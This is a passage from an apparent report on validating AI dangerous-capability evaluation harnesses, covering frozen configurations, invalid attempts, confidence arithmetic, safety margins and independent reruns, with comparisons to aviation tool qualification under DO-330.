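Complete logs also let evaluators correct a score later. Chen could not repeat the original attempts because the provider did not keep fixed versions of the models, so Chen repeated the stored tool calls instead. All 33,402 results matched the originals exactly, and the 137 attempts that the fault could not have affected kept their original scores. Both findings were strong evidence that the corrected scores for all 4,320 attempts were right.

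### Frozen configurations and retesting

The evidence applies only to the harness the developer tested, so the developer has to freeze the code, tasks, containers, limits, model version and results format before a threshold evaluation. Gilda and Gilda changed their harness's output format 13 times in five weeks. They warn that without version numbers, an analysis program can combine incompatible results without anyone noticing. Freezing a faulty harness only makes its errors repeatable, so it does not replace testing.

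Developers may object that they change their harnesses for every new model. Aviation has the same difficulty with tools that change quickly. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that uses mathematical methods to find software errors, says the program may need requalification after each release that changes its capabilities.

Under DO-330, as Zietsman explains, the need to requalify a tool after a change depends on whether the change affects the connection between the tool's output and the claim it supports. A redesigned log viewer may need no retesting, while a one-line change to a time limit could make every hard challenge impossible to complete.

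Once someone has prepared the reference solutions and wrong attempts, the developer can run them automatically after every change, without a language model. The objection still applies to new tasks, which need new solutions, and to elicitation, which the developer has to check again for each model. A developer that replaces half its challenges every time will also repeat much of the work, which is a good reason to keep a stable core and change the rest more often.

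### Responding to invalid attempts

Some attempts will fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a harness stop the evaluation when it detects an interruption in an outside service. DO-330's approach to robustness is similar. According to Pothon, a tool's requirements should list the ways the tool could fail and define its response to each, to prevent wrong output.

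The developer should decide how to count invalid attempts before seeing the score. Suppose infrastructure errors ended 60 of the 1,200 attempts in the example, and the harness recorded all 60 as failures. The score is 32% if the developer counts them as failures, 33.7% if it leaves them out, and 37% if it counts them all as successes. Even the highest figure is below the 40% threshold, so the errors cannot change the decision.

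With 96 invalid attempts, the highest figure would reach 40%, and the developer could no longer rule out the capability without rerunning some of them. A simple rule would be to rerun every invalid attempt and delay the conclusion until too few remain to change it. If the same challenge keeps breaking, someone has to repair it, because further reruns will produce the same error.

### A correct harness can run the wrong test

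Even if all this evidence is good, the hacking challenges may not resemble real attacks. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, acknowledges this limit for its own software, whose tests show that the code follows the written specification but not that the method works.

Barrett and colleagues calculated how doubts about separate claims combine in a seven-part fragment of the cyber argument by Goemans and colleagues. The conclusion holds only if all seven parts do. If the parts are independent, the developer needs 99.3% confidence in each one to have 95% confidence in the conclusion. With 95% confidence in each part, overall confidence is only about 70%. Barrett and colleagues caution that other structures, such as several different arguments for the same claim, could give better results. They also found it difficult to put credible numbers on confidence.

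The calculation helps a developer decide where to do more work. Suppose a developer is 99% confident in its harness but only 70% confident that the challenges represent real attacks. If the two are independent, its combined confidence is about 69%. A perfect harness would raise that only to 70%, so the developer should improve the challenges first.

If the figures are reversed, testing the harness has a much larger effect. Widely used benchmarks have had scoring and environment faults, which makes 99% confidence in an untested harness hard to justify. Qualification is therefore worth considering, even though it doesn't establish whether the test is valid.

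### Margins, reruns and disclosure as alternatives

A wide safety margin may take less work than testing the harness. If the developer in the example acts at a measured score of 30% instead of 40%, it would still catch a model at the 40% threshold even if the scorer rejected a quarter of the valid solutions. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds to protect against weak elicitation. Margins are particularly useful there because no known-answer test can show that the scaffold brought out everything the model can do.

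A margin causes more safe models to be restricted. At 32%, the model in the example would now trigger stronger safeguards. A margin also protects only against errors smaller than itself. If a software fault recorded every success as a failure, the score would be zero and no margin would help, but running a single reference solution would expose the fault. A wide margin therefore reduces the amount of known-answer testing needed but does not eliminate it.

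| Approach | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wider margin | Covers errors that nobody can test for directly | Someone has to guess how large those errors are |
| Independent rerun | Can reveal faults in both the software and the elicitation | Expensive, and a second low score may have the same cause |
| Disclosure alone | Costs little and lets outsiders check the work | Someone has to look, and some tasks are too dangerous to publish |
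| Graded assurance | Tests parts of the harness against known answers | Cannot show that the test is valid or the elicitation complete |

Of the approaches in the table, only an independent rerun with a separately built harness could replace qualification entirely. Disclosure is weakest when the developer uses it alone, and the regularization mistake persisted even though METR's analysis code was public.

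Another possibility is to place outside evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says embedded evaluators could see how staff make and document decisions and find gaps between written policies and practice. They could also choose which faults to plant and watch the reference solutions run on the exact configuration used for the model, without dangerous tasks leaving the company. They would need access to the code and enough technical skill to test it, since interviews alone would not reveal a faulty scorer.

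Under graded assurance, the amount of testing a harness needs depends on how close the score is to the threshold and which other checks the score would replace. Every evaluation could begin with tests using an agent that does nothing and a few reference solutions. If the score is close to the threshold and would replace expert red teaming, the harness could require tests with 59 or more reference solutions, tests with planted faults, and a review of failed attempts. A developer that could not gather this evidence in time could keep the red teaming and make a weaker claim based on the score. Similarly, an aircraft developer can use a tool at a lower qualification level by keeping the other checks.

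Gilda and Gilda also propose fixed grades of evidence, but acknowledge that these could turn into bureaucracy. A harness could keep passing tests on the same reference solutions while new models solve the tasks in different ways. Whenever a reviewer finds a valid solution that the scorer rejected, the developer should add it to the reference set so that the tests keep up with what models submit.
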